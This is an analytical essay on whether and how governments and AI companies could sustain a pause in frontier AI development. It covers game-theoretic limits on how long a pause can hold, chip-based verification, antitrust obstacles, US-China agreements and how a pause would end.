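A party that keeps the pause gets R every month, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A party that cheats gets T for k months and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the pause pays at least as well if R ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ, which rearranges to:

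δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the scores from the one-shot game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9 a month, δᵏ is 0.53 for a lag of six months and 0.48 for seven. Restraint therefore holds for lags of up to six months.

A possible change of government shortens the longest tolerable lag. Let q be the chance each month that a new government ends the pause, after which both sides race. The reward for holding back comes only if the pause is still in force, so δ(1 − q) replaces δ. With q = 0.02 the longest tolerable lag falls to five months, and with q = 0.05 it falls to four. The expectation that a successor might end the pause is enough to shorten the lag, even before either government changes.

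Those values of q mean a 22 or 46 per cent chance that a new government ends the pause within a year, which is high by historical standards. About one change of government in eight ended a restraint in the historical cases. If governments changed every four years, that rate would make q about 0.003, and the limit would stay at six months.

These figures are illustrative. They assume two identical parties, fixed payoffs, certain detection after exactly k months and no false alarms. They also assume that a cheat keeps no advantage once its rival responds. That is doubtful for AI, where a secret lead might last, which would shorten the tolerable lag. The choice of δ matters most. At 0.9, a payoff a year away counts for only 28 per cent of its value. At 0.99, restraint would survive a lag of 68 months, which is still less than the six years or more for which the Soviet Union hid its biological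 weapons programme.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

The repeated game leaves out the cost of inspections and the computing power that countries could keep adding during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes both in a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up what the leader has already discovered. In the baseline, diffusion initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs about 12 months to close the six-month gap.

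Suppose that both countries pause but keep building data centres, and computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it began after two years. The leader has to discover the breach and respond within that time.

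Gan then works out when deterring a breach becomes too expensive:

1. Each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both keep, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 from an open race. A cheat caught in time ends up in the race, so it risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7. Inspectors have to catch about 32 per cent of attempts in time to make cheating unattractive.
2. Inspectors find breaches at random, at an average rate that depends on how intensively they look. To catch 32 per cent of attempts within w months, this rate has to be at least 0.383/w a month.
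3. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the rate. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so the highest affordable rate is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month.
4. The two limits meet when w is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on deterrence costs more than the countries will pay.

The growth of computing power makes the window shrink, but the date depends on numbers that Gan chose. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, from which the payoffs follow. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a good deal:

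| Assumption changed | Last month at which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and does its own research | The pause never starts |
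| The leader could also cheat faster as its computing power grows, and 12 months' progress would be decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

The standard of deterrence is also low, since 68 per cent of secret advances would still succeed at the minimum level of monitoring. A government that feared for its survival would probably want better odds. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the baseline the leader would still reach the final level of capability first after restarting.

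The payoffs in Gan's game assume milder risks than the rest of the scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the game uses that figure, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The pause can then hold only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4.

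The 18.9-month figure therefore deserves little weight. Still, a pause that stopped training but let data centres multiply would get harder to keep, so negotiators would have good reason to limit new chips too.

### What inspectors could and could not see

Many proposals for AI agreements borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so and found that they regularly acknowledge large differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Four of these differences matter for a pause.

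Unlike an underground nuclear test, AI training produces no seismic signal, so inspectors need access to a data centre, or at least to its records, to learn what its chips are doing.

AI also earns revenue, unlike a nuclear test. A pause therefore lacks the condition that explained most of the earlier cases, which was that the activity had little value to whoever gave it up. One answer, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is to let companies use the chips freed by a pause to serve customers with existing models, though they would still lose the income from better ones.

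Eisenhower could stop American nuclear tests because the government ran them, but private companies lead frontier AI development. A president who agreed to an AI pause would need legal power over several companies, and so would the rival country's leader.

Software also keeps improving. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slowest of those rates, and fewer than 30 at the fastest. A pause would probably slow this progress, but Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some research for restraint to last more than a few months.

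Defenders of the analogy point to the hardware. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips, and a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Hatz reports the researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. However, chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

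In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe how a "Compute Pause Button" might work. A global register would track chips from the factory to the user, and hardware limits would stop clusters from training models with more than a set amount of computation. They concede that some of the hardware does not exist yet and that any fixed limit soon goes out of date. They propose that an expert panel lower the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before.

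In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir objects that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. He is right about models, since developers make many copies during training, the weights of the largest open models are only about a terabyte, and Barnett says nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. But a pause on new training mainly requires inspectors to watch chips. They can do this because chips are physical objects in known buildings, at least until smugglers or hidden facilities hold enough of them to train a new model.

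The 1963 test ban avoided a similar problem by leaving out underground tests. The AI equivalent would be a ban on very large training runs, but it would be less effective each year as smaller runs became more powerful.

### Pacing by companies, and the antitrust problem

Companies can slow down faster than any legislature can make them. They know their own systems best and can adjust a pause as they learn more, which OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could go further if they all trusted the same outside risk assessments. Each company could then lower its risk a little, check that the others had followed, and repeat. The group calls this process fragile because one defector could restart the race.

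The proposals of November 2026 don't remove that weakness. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI doesn't explain what role the government would play in its movable cap on AI's intelligence or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity, the proposed measure, in different ways.

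American companies that wanted to slow down together would also have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. Acting for the sake of safety may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. An agreement to delay better models looks similar. The companies could reply that they were setting a safety standard, which courts usually judge by weighing its effects on competition. It is unclear how a court would treat a short, verified pause.

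The Sherman Act's ban on agreements doesn't prevent a company from pausing on its own, and competitors may jointly ask Congress for a law. Reciprocal promises are riskier, because regulators could treat a public offer to pause if a rival does the same as an invitation to collude. Antitrust law thus leaves companies freest to promise unilateral restraint, which puts them at the greatest competitive disadvantage. A statute requiring every company to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

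### Domestic law first

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could begin without waiting for China. It proposes four measures, from the simplest to the most demanding:

- A temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results the companies publish.
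- A rule that companies may use AI in their own AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- A limit on the risk each company may create, as judged by independent assessors with inside access.

The group would choose between the minimum shares and the rule on older models, but considers the risk limit the best option if regulators can run it competently.

The paper argues that the United States has enough of a lead over China to slow down. It puts that lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. A slowdown would leave China less to copy and give American companies time to protect their existing models and methods. China might slow down too, and if it threatened to overtake the United States, American companies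 could speed up again.

Gan's results partly contradict this plan. In a simulation where the follower keeps racing, a limit on monthly risk raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, and a rule that research must use older models raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most towards the end, when models are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up. Fixed shares of computing power, with 5 per cent for research on capabilities and 25 per cent for safety, cut the risk to 41 per cent.

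The AI Futures Project prefers risk limits because they slow development late, when it thinks extra time is most valuable. That makes sense if China also slows down or the United States keeps its option to accelerate, which Gan's fixed rules leave out. In both analyses, a pause by the United States alone could last about a year, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Gan took the size of the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project.

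Critics also worry about who would write the law. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to hold back competitors. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, while the argument over AI is public. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from smaller rivals.

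### The case against holding back

Anthropic's argument for weakening its pledge to pause, that the least careful developer would otherwise set the pace, applies to countries as well.

In Gan's model, more caution by the leader beyond a certain point mostly gives the follower's more dangerous programme time to catch up. The leader can slow down until it spends only about 0.85 per cent of its computing power on improving its models, and still finish just ahead of the follower. If it spends a quarter of its computing power on safety research, its own models then account for only about four percentage points of the risk of catastrophe, but the follower's account for 64. The total risk is 67 per cent, compared with 41 per cent under the less cautious rule. This result depends on the assumption that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate.

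Amir adds that neither the United States nor China would accept a freeze it could not verify, and that restrictions have not stopped China before. Within a year of tighter American controls on chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced processors for a Huawei phone. He would focus on rules that each country has reason to follow whatever the other does, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force and keeping a crisis line open between governments.

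Those rules would be easier to keep than a pause, but they cover the use of AI in war and would do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control during training. The argument about careless rivals also depends on the leader being more careful and using its lead for safety. It is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but much weaker against a pause that both sides can verify.

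### An agreement between the United States and China

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make the most ambitious case for joint restraint. They compare an internationally coordinated halt with three alternatives that they consider unacceptably dangerous: an American national project to build advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They prefer a halt largely because they believe superintelligent AI built soon would probably cause human extinction. Readers who think this unlikely will give more weight to the benefits that a halt delays. Barnett and Scher also want governments to build an "off switch", the means to monitor and stop dangerous development, before anyone decides to use it, and even a government that doubts the need for a halt could want that option.

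An agreement helps mainly by letting both countries pause for longer without either being overtaken. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 per cent risk of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 29 per cent after a 12-month pause by the leader alone. After a 24-month pause by both, the risk is 7 per cent. That figure assumes that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's programme; if it doesn't, the risk is 79 per cent.

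Historical and theoretical work differ on when rivals are most likely to agree to a pause. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. That suggests waiting until China has caught up. In Gan's model, however, rivals that are nearly equal have the least time to respond to cheating, so their agreement needs more monitoring and may never start. A country with a clear lead might therefore find it easier to keep to a pause but harder to persuade its rival to agree to one.

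### How a pause would end

Negotiators would also have to decide when to lift the restrictions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none that defined when its purpose would be achieved and it could end. Most instead specify how a dissatisfied member may leave.

Those withdrawal clauses give a new government a lawful way out. George W. Bush used one in 2002 to take the United States out of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which Nixon had signed. Finke would still include such a clause in an AI agreement, with four months' notice, in case a country outside it began to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Unlike a secret breach, an open withdrawal would at least warn the other members.

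Finke proposes a first term of five years for the pause, during which a new organisation would work out what safety research and social preparation had to achieve before the limits could rise. If the members could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to race would then only have to reject both the conditions and the extension.

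Five years is also more than three times as long as Gan's baseline pause can hold. The international pause in the AI Futures Project's own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is equally long, from 2035 to 2040. The group warns that chips accumulated during a pause could cause very rapid progress once it ended, and has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power. That would discourage a sudden exit, but rivals would have to accept a threat to some of their most valuable infrastructure.

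### The time left to governments

Governments could lose the ability to impose a pause before they decide they want one. Barnett identifies 15 ways this might happen, including the spread of untracked chips, training across many small sites, the release of a dangerous model and economic dependence on AI. He thinks only four would be readily reversible, among them the political influence of AI companies and a refusal to accept inspections. Governments cannot recall a dangerous model's weights through a later agreement once someone has published them.

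Barnett recommends that governments start by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor data centres and requiring companies to report what their models can do. He also wants the United States and China to exchange information about AI, and notes that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep mistrust. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and he admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, which makes his warning hard to test. But none of the steps he recommends requires anyone to stop training, and a chip register built now could make later inspections cheaper. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause by almost 13 months.
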